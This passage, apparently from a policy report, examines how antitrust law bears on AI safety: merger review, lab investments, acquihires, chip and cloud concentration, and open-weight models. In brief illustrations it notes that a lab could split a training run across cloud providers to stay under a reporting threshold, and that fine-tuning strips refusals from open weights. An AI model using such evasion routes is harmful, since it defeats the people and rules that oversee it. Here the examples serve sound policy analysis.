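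Labs can ask the CMA and the Commission for advice before they act. The CMA invites companies to discuss environmental agreements informally and has promised not to fine any that consulted it in good faith if it raised no concerns. The Commission can issue informal guidance letters on new questions, although courts don't have to follow them. Neither can prevent private suits for damages, but those damages are not tripled.

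American permission would carry little weight in Europe, as a case about wood pulp shows. In 1984 the European Commission found that foreign pulp producers had colluded on the prices they charged in Europe. Some of the American producers belonged to an export association that was exempt from US antitrust law under a 1918 statute, and they argued that Europe could not punish what Congress allowed. The EU's highest court rejected the argument in 1988. It held that European law applied because the producers had carried out their agreement in Europe, and that the two systems did not conflict because the American statute permitted the association but did not require it. The court later threw out most of the Commission's findings for lack of proof, but its ruling on this point stands. British law likewise covers agreements that companies carry out in the United Kingdom.

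Anthropic and OpenAI sell to customers in the EU and the UK, so each jurisdiction could fine them up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue for a pause that delayed their models there, even if Congress had exempted the pause from American antitrust law. The labs would be in a stronger position if an American statute ordered them to pause, because they could then argue that they had no choice, which the pulp producers could not.

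## Merger review, investments and joint AI projects

Labs that merge don't need to agree with each other to slow down, because a single company sets the pace for all its models. Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply to decisions inside one company, but section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the merger itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggested mergers as a way to reduce racing, and in a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, consolidation helps in some settings.

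A merger removes a competitor but keeps its researchers and chips in the race. If two trailing labs combine, they may catch up with the leader, which then has more reason to hurry. If the leader buys the runner-up, its lead grows and it can be more cautious. Under race models, the merger that an antitrust enforcer would oppose most strongly is therefore usually the safer one. But that merger would leave fewer companies able to contradict the leader's claims about its safeguards.

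### How merger review works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before they close a deal above a certain size. That threshold rose to $133.9 million in February 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds & Fees Announced* (2026). After filing, companies usually wait 30 days before closing. An agency with concerns can send a "second request" for documents, which often extends the wait by months.

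Enforcers measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of every company's squared market share. Suppose five labs have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of a market. The squares are 900, 625, 400, 225 and 100, so the index is 2,250. If the third lab buys the fourth, the new company has 35 percent, and the index becomes 1,225 + 900 + 625 + 100 = 2,850. The increase of 600 is twice the product of the two merging companies' shares.

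Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. They presume the same if the merged company has more than 30 percent of the market and the index rises by more than 100. The example fails both tests, and it would also have failed the looser 2010 test, which set the thresholds at 2,500 and 200. Any merger among these five labs would fail, since combining even the two smallest would raise the index by 300, to 2,550. A lab with 30 percent of the market would exceed the 100-point limit by buying one with 2 percent, because the index would rise by 2 × 30 × 2, or 120.

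The Biden administration wrote these guidelines, and the Trump administration's enforcers surprised many lawyers by keeping them. Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines* notes that critics consider the thresholds very low. But the thresholds only create presumptions, which the companies can try to rebut, and the agencies choose which deals to challenge. The Global Legal Post's *United States Market Insights* describes the current enforcers as pragmatic and friendly to deals, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* see the Justice Department's new, narrower second requests in much the same way.

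The index also depends on how market share is measured. Britain's CMA used website visits when it looked at chatbots, but a lab that sells mostly to businesses would have a small share by that measure, and a lab with a powerful unreleased model might have a small share by any measure of sales. Market shares are therefore a poor guide to which merger would matter most for catastrophic risk.

### Why safety is hard to plead

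Merging companies can argue that the deal will create benefits, which antitrust lawyers call efficiencies. Under the guidelines, these benefits must be verifiable, must be unattainable without the merger, and must help customers enough to prevent any loss of competition. Courts have rarely, if ever, allowed an otherwise illegal merger on this ground alone.

Suppose the labs with 20 and 15 percent of the market say that each has half of a good method for detecting deceptive models. The agencies would ask why the labs can't license the halves to each other. The labs would have a weaker argument if they said that the merged company could test each model for six months rather than three because it would have one less rival. Customers would then get new models later because there was less competition, and the guidelines don't count a benefit that comes from giving customers worse terms.

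In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that an anticompetitive merger is still illegal even if it might seem beneficial "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". The lives that a slower AI race might save are a benefit of that kind. An agency could still consider them privately and decide not to sue, but a state attorney general or an injured rival could sue anyway.

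A lab close to bankruptcy has a better argument for merging. Courts allow an otherwise illegal merger if the target is about to fail and no other available buyer would harm competition less. This could matter for safety because a failed lab's model weights would be among its most valuable assets, and its creditors would want to sell them.

### Stakes in the labs

In February 2025, a group led by Elon Musk and backed by xAI made an unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI, but OpenAI's board rejected it. This was probably the closest that two frontier labs have come to merging. SpaceX's purchase of xAI a year later joined two companies that Musk already controlled, so it did not eliminate a competitor.

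The large cloud companies have bought stakes in the AI labs. In 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over documents about three such partnerships, which its staff described in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The cloud companies got equity and a share of revenue, along with consultation or exclusivity rights that varied from deal to deal. The labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". Anthropic reportedly promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's over five years.

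The staff worried that these terms could make it hard for other developers to get computing power and for the labs to switch suppliers. They also worried about what the investors could learn, since all three make competing models. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Ferguson, who was still a commissioner, partly dissented. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) stressed that AI could drive innovation and growth.

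The CMA has examined several AI deals and stopped none of them, though for differing reasons. It can review a deal only if two businesses cease to be distinct, which can happen when one gains "material influence" over the other's policy, and only if the businesses are large enough in Britain. In September 2024 it cleared Amazon's investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies together had less than a quarter of any British market. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* explains that it therefore didn't have to decide whether Amazon had material influence. That November it found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that Google held non-voting shares and had no seat on the board, and that other investors had the same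 or similar consultation rights.

Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, so the CMA examined whether that influence had since grown into control. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Microsoft had a "high level of material influence", but OpenAI had recently become less dependent on it for computing. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* adds that its decision was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected government pressure for economic growth had affected the outcome.

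The CMA's decision on Amazon's investment in Anthropic would probably be different now. Parliament has since raised the turnover threshold to £100 million, but Anthropic has grown by far more than the threshold has. The CMA has four months to act after a deal becomes public, so it could no longer reopen the old investments, but it could review a large new one.

American prosecutors came closest to breaking up one of these partnerships. After a judge ruled that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly, the Justice Department and a group of states proposed in November 2024 to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic told the court that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and Microsoft, VOA reported. Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025) quotes a Google-backed AI company's warning that a sale would hurt it in "the tight race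 at the AI frontier". The plaintiffs dropped the idea in March 2025. The DOJ's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) cites a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The plaintiffs asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments, because they still worried that it could use its capital to influence AI companies.

Since then, ownership of the labs has become more interconnected. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

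### Hiring a company without buying it

A large company can get most of what it wants from a start-up by hiring its staff and licensing its technology, which lawyers call an acquihire or a reverse acquihire. Premerger notification covers purchases of voting shares, assets and control of unincorporated businesses. Hiring people is not such a purchase. Neither is taking a non-exclusive license, because the start-up can still license the technology to others.

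| Deal | Who moved | What else the buyer got |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Almost the whole team, with two co-founders | License for $620 million, plus $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Founders and about two-thirds of the staff | License to the technology |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | The chief executive, who now helps lead Google's Gemini models | License, in a deal worth $2.7 billion |
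| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | The chief executive | 49 percent of the company, for about $15 billion |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | The chief executive and some staff | License, no shares |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | The founder | Non-exclusive license to chip technology |

American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* reports the payments to Inflection. Meta reportedly took non-voting shares in Scale, and companies don't have to notify the antitrust agencies when they buy such shares.

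The agencies can still challenge a deal that nobody had to report (Mondaq, *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*). In January 2026 Ferguson said the FTC was beginning to examine whether acquihires were "an attempt to get around" merger review. No regulator had undone one by then, according to The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). In a February letter released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), three Democratic senators asked both agencies to review the Nvidia, Meta and Google–Windsurf deals.

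The CMA has already concluded that, in Britain, hiring a team with the relevant know-how can count as a merger even if the buyer gets nothing else. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, it reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless people keep developing it, so the team is the core of the business. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and competitors didn't see it as much of a threat. Those reasons for clearance would not apply if a company hired away most of a leading lab's staff.

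These deals have a safety drawback that merger review wouldn't detect. The start-up keeps its released models and its customers, but the people who know the models' weaknesses now work elsewhere. But a small lab with few safety staff may do less harm as part of a company that has more. To learn which effect is larger, regulators would have to ask about safety staff and testing, which a competition authority has little reason to do.

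### What investors do to safety

Investors' money pays for a lab's safety research along with everything else. A careful lab that could not afford chips would soon have no frontier model. If Anthropic is more cautious than its rivals, the prosecutors were probably right to let Google keep its stake. But Google's money also makes Anthropic a faster competitor, and a forced sale would have slowed it down.

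Spending commitments may put more pressure on a lab than shareholders do. Anthropic's commitment to spend $4 billion with Amazon averaged $800 million a year, which it owed whether or not it had a new model to sell. A lab with that commitment could use the computing for safety research during a six-month pause, but it would still owe $400 million while its sales suffered. Larger commitments make it harder for a lab to pause, even if no investor asks it to continue.

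Google's contract also gives it the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA removed the list of those issues from its published decision, but a long pause in training would presumably be one. Google, a rival AI developer, could therefore advise Anthropic on whether to pause, and a plaintiff might call that conversation an agreement between competitors. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's investment, although Google and Anthropic had signed the first version of the contract in October 2022.

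In November 2023, Microsoft influenced who ran OpenAI without using any votes. On November 17, OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to be able to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board accused him of a lack of candor, not of neglecting safety. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, most of the staff threatened to accept, and Altman returned four days later. The CMA opened its inquiry partly because Microsoft had potentially played an important role in his return. A board that wanted to stop a dangerous project could face the same threat.

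The partnerships also give investors a close view of a competitor's work. FTC staff found that cloud companies received information on their partners' models, development methods, finances and chip needs, and that some partners could place engineers in each other's companies. One internal document mentioned the risk of a cloud company "cloning" its partner's research. Scale AI supplied training data to several of Meta's rivals, and within days of Meta's investment, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. This access could be useful in a pause, since a cloud company can see whether a customer has stopped a large training run. But if the cloud company also trains frontier models, the labs would be trusting a competitor to check on them.

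When one AI lab owns a stake in another, the two can become less eager to beat each other. Google reportedly owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in 2025. If Google wins a customer who would have brought Anthropic $100 in profit, it gains $100 but loses $14 on its stake. An antitrust enforcer would worry about this effect because it weakens competition, but weaker competition also makes a race less intense. In the two-team race described earlier, with a lead of 0.3 and the highest enmity, the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to about 65 percent if the laggard owned 14 percent of the leader. That is a small gain in safety, and larger stakes would weaken competition more.

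Shared suppliers also create a common point of failure. A break-in at one cloud company could expose the model weights of several labs. A lab can protect itself against outages by using several clouds, as Anthropic does, but it then has to secure its models in more places.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Keeping that promise would result in a voluntary consolidation. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of when the promise might apply. But OpenAI would judge whether the condition had been met. A lab's leaders usually believe that they are ahead or about to be, and that they are the careful ones, so they might never conclude that it had.

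OpenAI was a non-profit research group when it made this promise. Its business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a public mission against shareholders' returns. The directors could probably still keep the promise, so but investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into the company would lose heavily if they did. A rival would have little chance of enforcing the charter in court, and no project is known to have received help under it.

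Antitrust law would treat the two halves of the promise differently. Suppose OpenAI were the lab with a 30 percent share in the earlier example and shut down on its own. If its customers spread among the other four labs in proportion to their market shares, the index would rise from 2,250 to about 2,755, and no agency could object, because a company may leave a market when it likes. If OpenAI instead handed its models, staff and customers to the lab with 25 percent, the index would rise to 3,750, and the agencies would treat the transfer as an acquisition and presume it illegal.

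OpenAI could offer more limited help, such as non-exclusive licenses to its safety methods or the use of its spare computing. That would be much easier to defend and would deliver a good part of the safety benefit. Investors could complicate a larger deal. If Anthropic agreed to come under another lab's control, for example, Amazon would have a right to hear about it first and time to make a counteroffer.

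### One project instead of several

Some writers want to replace the competing labs with a single project. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take over the development of superintelligence and argued that it should. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, had proposed that one international body develop the most advanced AI and that governments forbid anyone else from doing so.

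The labs could not easily build such a project by themselves. If the five labs in the example pooled all their frontier work, they would end competition in the whole market. Under the guidelines the agencies withdrew in 2024, such a joint venture would normally have counted as a merger if it lasted ten years or more. Congress would have to authorize or order it.

A single American project would end the race among American labs, so none of them would have to cut testing to beat a domestic rival. But Chinese labs are not far behind, so the international race would continue, and a project with military backing could make it worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and invite sabotage. A joint project with China would avoid this problem, but it would need more trust than the two governments have shown.

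The security argument for merging labs is stronger. If each of five labs has a 10 percent chance each year of losing its best model to spies, the chance that at least one loses it is 41 percent. A single project with the same protection would have a 10 percent chance, and a government could probably protect it better. But it would also attract far more attackers, and a successful thief would get everybody's best ideas at once. Merging would still be worth it if the chance of theft stayed below 41 percent. However, a government could get much of the same benefit by requiring better security at all five labs without merging them.

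The strongest objection to a single project is that people could abuse its power. Davidson and colleagues worry about a small group having exclusive access to the best AI, which a single project would create by design. When there are several labs, they can check one another's models for hidden loyalties, and a worried employee can move to a competitor, whereas leaving a single project might mean leaving the field. Hadshar and Davidson weighed all three arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively opposed centralizing, mainly because it would concentrate power. That seems the better conclusion unless the race among American labs turns out to be much more dangerous than the race with China.

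A joint project that begins in an emergency can also last long after it ends. In 1917 a patent fight between the Wright and Curtiss companies was holding up the production of military aircraft, so the US government pushed manufacturers to pool their patents. The pool survived until 1975, when the companies agreed to dissolve it to settle a Justice Department suit. The department had alleged that members had little reason to invest in better inventions because they had to share them.

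## Concentration in chips and cloud computing

Labs that never merge may still depend on the same few suppliers. One Taiwanese company makes the chips that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a handful of cloud firms own most of the data centers where they run. Competition authorities worry about this because whoever controls the chips can decide which labs can compete. Some people who work on AI safety see an opportunity, since a government trying to find or stop a dangerous training run would have to deal with only a few companies.

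### From lithography to the cloud

Chip designers such as Nvidia send their designs to a chipmaker, which uses light to print them onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds machines that print with it. Belfield and Hua (2022), in *Compute and Antitrust*, compare the precision of advanced lithography to hitting a thumb with a laser pointer from the Moon. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC or a specialist firm then packages each processor with fast memory, and cloud companies install the finished chips in data centers and rent them out.

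*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives market shares for most of these stages, some from as early as 2020. Later estimates suggest that TSMC's share has grown since, while the combined share of the three big cloud companies has stayed at a little over 60 percent.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Share | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 2024 |
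| Contract manufacturing, advanced chips | TSMC and Samsung | about 90% and 10% | 2020 |
| Contract manufacturing, all chips | TSMC | about 70% | 2025 |
| Data center graphics processors | Nvidia | over 90% | 2023 |
| Cloud computing, worldwide | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | about 29%, 20% and 13% | 2025 |
| Cloud computing, Britain | Amazon and Microsoft | up to 70% together | 2025 |

These shares depend heavily on how one defines the market. Belfield and Hua put Nvidia at 20 percent of graphics processors, far behind Intel, because they counted the processors in ordinary laptops. Only the data center figure matters for frontier AI, and even that leaves out the chips Google designs with Broadcom. Google uses those chips itself and rents them to Anthropic.

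New suppliers can't appear quickly. Belfield and Hua report that in 2022 an advanced chip factory cost about $10 billion and took several years to build, and that EUV machines took decades to develop. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also lists packaging, high-bandwidth memory and energy permits as bottlenecks. Breaking up a dominant chip designer would not relieve those.

### Compute as a point of control

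Sastry and colleagues, who included Belfield and OpenAI researchers, argue that compute is the easiest input to AI for a government to control. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but those are hard to see, hard to count or easy to copy.

A large training run is hard to hide because it can need tens of thousands of specialized chips and a data center that draws more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers of that size existed in 2023.

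The owner of a chip can also keep other people from using it, and a cloud company can cut off a customer by disconnecting their account. Access to an algorithm is harder to restrict. The US government tried in the 1970s with a new encryption algorithm, RSA, and failed, because anyone who has read an algorithm can use it and pass it on.

Compute is easy to measure too. Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips, each capable of a quadrillion operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed. After 29 days it will have performed about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply. The cloud company can estimate this from the number of chips and the length of the rental, without reading any of the lab's data or code.

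Since so few companies supply compute, a government could require them to report large training runs and to refuse customers who hide their identity or break safety rules. Chipmakers could keep a register of who owns each advanced chip. Sastry and colleagues also discuss more intrusive measures, such as requiring several parties to approve a training run before it starts, but they disagree about which of these would be desirable.

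These controls work much better before a model exists than afterward. Training takes an enormous amount of compute, but running one copy of the finished model takes little, so anyone who steals the weights can run them almost anywhere. Some dangerous models, such as small ones specialized in biology, may never need much compute. Better algorithms also make any fixed compute threshold less effective. If they halved the necessary compute every eight months, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter of that in sixteen months and would no longer trigger a report.

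American controls on exporting advanced chips to China already rely on Nvidia and its customers in this way, and the controls have had trouble. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company, over possible violations. American authorities say that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department had also looked into Megaspeed but stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*.

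Nobody has proved any wrongdoing, and the lawyer may have had a good argument. But the episode illustrates a drawback of relying on a dominant supplier. Although a government then has only one company to supervise, that company is the most valuable in the world, and its lawyers can get a hearing where a smaller firm's might not.

### What the same suppliers can do to a lab

A supplier's power to refuse dangerous customers also lets it refuse promising ones. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law journal article, warns that companies that already dominate the markets around AI could come to dominate AI itself, even if their models are not the best. It examines three tactics. A cloud company might refuse to sell computing to a lab that competes with its own models. A chip designer might supply only customers who promise not to buy from its rivals, or sell its best chips only to customers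 who also buy its other products.

The largest cloud companies also have reason to favor certain labs, since they own stakes in some and sell to others. Suppliers can charge high prices as well. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75 percent in its 2025 financial year.

American antitrust law rarely stops a company acting alone from refusing a customer. The Supreme Court held in 1919 that a company may generally choose its customers, and in *Trinko* (2004) it kept the exceptions narrow, partly because a company has less reason to build something it will have to share. A cloud company can therefore turn away a suspicious customer with little legal risk, and a competitor of an AI lab it favors with only slightly more. The law gives neither customer much right to an explanation.

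### Nvidia's cases

The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's business practices for years and was reviewing its latest acquisition in October, as Hess (2026) reported in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*. It hasn't sued. Bao (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relayed a Reuters report that officials were asking whether Nvidia offered larger allotments of chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. When chips are scarce, a lab may care more about its place in the queue than about the price, so such an offer could take sales from companies with better networking equipment.

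The department is also examining whether Nvidia designed its licensing deal with Groq to avoid merger review, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's latest acquisition is Hugging Face, for $12.9 billion, which it expects to complete in the first half of 2027. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the concern that Nvidia would control a key distribution point for AI. Nvidia promises that the platform will keep supporting other companies' chips. In November, Yang (2026), on the Chinese site DoNews, relayed a Semafor report that the antitrust inquiry is separate from the Megaspeed inquiry and that nothing pointed to criminal charges against Nvidia or its former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

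European officials have been wary of Nvidia but have mostly not stopped its plans. In December 2024 the European Commission approved its purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers get more work out of their chips. The Commission thought that Nvidia probably dominated the market for data center graphics processors but that customers would still have other software to choose from. France's competition authority raided Nvidia's offices in 2023 and was reportedly preparing charges in the summer of 2024.

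China's antitrust case against Nvidia shows how competition rules and security rules can conflict. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In 2022 the United States began barring Nvidia from selling those customers its best chips. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions of that approval. It didn't explain how, but a company can't easily comply when one government orders it to sell and another forbids it. That November the White House said China had agreed to end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce.

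### The cloud inquiries

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market for 21 months and found that Amazon and Microsoft together had as much as 70 percent of British customers' spending, as National Technology News reported in *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. Customers who wanted to switch providers had to pay fees to move their data and had to rebuild systems that didn't work elsewhere. Microsoft's licensing terms also hurt Amazon and Google, because many businesses need Microsoft's software whichever cloud they use. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, which ended in July 2025, recommended that the authority consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them.

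In March 2026 the CMA chose not to do that yet. It accepted promises from Amazon and Microsoft to cut the fees and make their services work better with others, and said it would investigate Microsoft's business software instead, starting in May. Its chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision. Tech Policy Press points out that the promises aren't binding. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the law firm Macfarlanes questioned whether the authority was using its new powers enough.

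The promises have had some effect. By October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped the fees for customers who move their data to another provider and had connected their data centers directly to competitors', starting with Google's (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The CMA wants further changes, will check again in spring 2027, and hasn't ruled out a full cloud investigation. It must decide on Microsoft's business software by February 13, 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

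In the United States, the FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 that includes its cloud licensing terms, and continued it under Ferguson in 2025. None of these cloud inquiries began because of AI safety. City AM reported in *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* that the CMA thought in 2025 that AI had so far had little influence on competition between cloud providers, but expected that to change.

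### Whether more suppliers would defeat monitoring

More competition among chip designers would hardly affect the monitoring of AI chips. TSMC makes the advanced AI chips that AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia design, so a register that started at the factory would count every chip, whoever designed it. The safety argument for concentration applies to only one stage of the supply chain, so antitrust enforcers can encourage competition at the others.

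Competition between cloud companies matters more, because a customer can split its work among them. Suppose the lab in the earlier example rents 25,000 chips from each of four companies. Each company handles 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so if the law requires a report only above 10²⁶, none of them has to file one. The direct links between rival data centers that the CMA encouraged could make this a little easier, though frontier training needs faster connections than most customers do.

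A common reporting rule would solve most of this. If every provider had to report runs above 10²⁵ operations, an agency could add up the reports on a customer that used four cloud companies. The companies would have to verify their customers' identities so that the agency could tell the four accounts belonged to one lab. Distillers have already used many false names to get access to chatbots, but an account that rents 25,000 chips gets more scrutiny than a chatbot account.

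Banking suggests that having many suppliers isn't a serious obstacle to customer checks. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, and all of them must check their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. The system is far from perfect, but its failures aren't confined to small banks. In 2024 TD Bank, one of the country's largest, pleaded guilty to money-laundering charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored.

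Refusing customers is harder to make effective than reporting them, because a rejected customer needs only one willing seller. Three cloud companies are therefore safer than thirty if refusal is voluntary, but if the law requires it, the number matters mainly because a regulator has more companies to inspect.

Suppliers outside American control are a bigger problem, and antitrust enforcement didn't create them. Truth on the Market's *The Missing Rival* argues that the usual account of AI concentration leaves out China, where different cloud companies dominate and Huawei designs its own chips. An American reporting rule wouldn't cover a training run in Inner Mongolia, no matter how few cloud companies America had.

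Antitrust and safety conflict over speed. A monopolist charges more and sells less, so Nvidia's high prices may be slowing AI down. If competition halved the price of chips, a lab could buy twice as many with the same money. Belfield and Hua found that the compute in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2021. At that rate, halving the price would bring the next generation of models forward by about six months, a one-time shift that would offset a quarter to half of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain by pacing. But while TSMC's factories are full, a lower price would mostly change who gets the chips.

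### Equal access with customer checks

A government could require the largest cloud companies to serve every customer that passes a safety check, and to do so on the same terms. Narechania and Sitaraman take this idea from the law of networks, platforms and utilities, which they want to apply to AI. Similarly, airlines generally have to carry anyone who pays the fare, but federal law lets them refuse a passenger who may endanger the flight.

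In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but it had not adopted the rule when the administration changed a year later. An equal-access rule would have to add to these checks a list of permitted reasons for refusal and a quick appeal to someone other than the cloud company. Without the appeal, a cloud company could protect a lab it favored by calling a competing lab unsafe and refusing to serve it.

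Equal-access rules are harder to write when chips are scarce. If a cloud company has 100,000 chips, its partner lab wants 80,000 and two other labs want 40,000 each, equal treatment might mean giving each lab 62.5 percent of its request. The labs would soon learn to ask for more than they need. The partner might also fairly object that its investor built the data center for it. Equal access would also help trailing labs catch up with the leader, and in the simplest models a closer race tends to be more dangerous.

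Belfield and Hua argued that competition authorities had neglected compute even though it is easier to regulate than data or talent. An authority can measure a company's chips and order the company to sell a data center or open it to competitors, but an engineer it transferred to another company could resign. Sastry and colleagues later reached a very similar conclusion about safety.

They also thought that agreements between companies to build security features into AI chips need not harm competition if the parties design them well. A bad design could shut out new entrants. If the agreed feature depended on one chipmaker's patent, and every cloud company promised to buy only chips with that feature, a new chipmaker would need its competitor's permission to sell to any of them. An open standard with cheap licenses would protect the public equally well.

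Public compute avoids some of these difficulties because researchers could use it to study dangerous behavior without asking a lab or cloud company for access. Britain opened its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in 2025, and the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot program since 2024 that gives academics computing time. California's frontier AI law also set up a group to plan a public cloud. But Isambard has about 5,400 chips, roughly a twentieth of the hypothetical lab's 100,000, so it is useful for testing models but far too small to train a frontier one. Its processors also come from Nvidia, one of the companies that contribute computing to the American pilot.

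## Open-weight models

A university with a few thousand chips can't train a frontier model, but it can download an open-weight one. A lab that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, close accounts, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Once a lab publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run them on private machines, retrain them, and sell the result in competition with the lab. The lab can publish a better version later, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. If Alder, in the earlier example, had published its model before finding that it could coach someone through growing a virus, a pause would not have removed the copies people had already made.

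### Cheaper models and more suppliers

In July 2024 FTC staff published a statement on the benefits and risks of open weights. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology think tank, quoted its main points to the commissioners. According to the statement, open-weight models help innovation and competition, give consumers more choice and cut costs, and some run on a customer's own device, which improves privacy and makes them easier to audit.

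A start-up that builds legal software on a closed model has to accept the lab's prices, and the lab may retire the model or launch competing legal software. With an open-weight model, the start-up can switch between hosting companies or run the model itself. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said that such models could "liberate startups from the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", as Bloomberg Government reported in *FTC's Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024). The same month, NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended that the government embrace openness while monitoring powerful models for risks.

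Buyers already save a lot by using open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares costs on hacking tasks that both an open and a closed model solved every time. At the developers' listed prices, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost 28 cents on tasks where Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These were the easier tasks, and V4-Pro did much worse on long attacks, but much commercial work is also easy.

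Openness can also help a dominant firm, particularly one that makes its money from other products. When thousands of companies run free models, Nvidia can sell them chips and cloud companies can rent them servers. A developer can open its model to attract customers and close later versions once they depend on it, a tactic FTC staff warned about in 2023. Licenses can also exclude rivals. Meta's license for Llama 2 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which let Meta withhold the model from its largest competitors.

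Open weights do not give anyone the means to train the next model. NTIA noted that Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. It called the effect of open weights on this imbalance uncertain. Open weights therefore do more for competition among companies that use models than among companies that build them, unless somebody keeps paying for new models to give away.

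### Removing the safeguards

Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on chosen examples.

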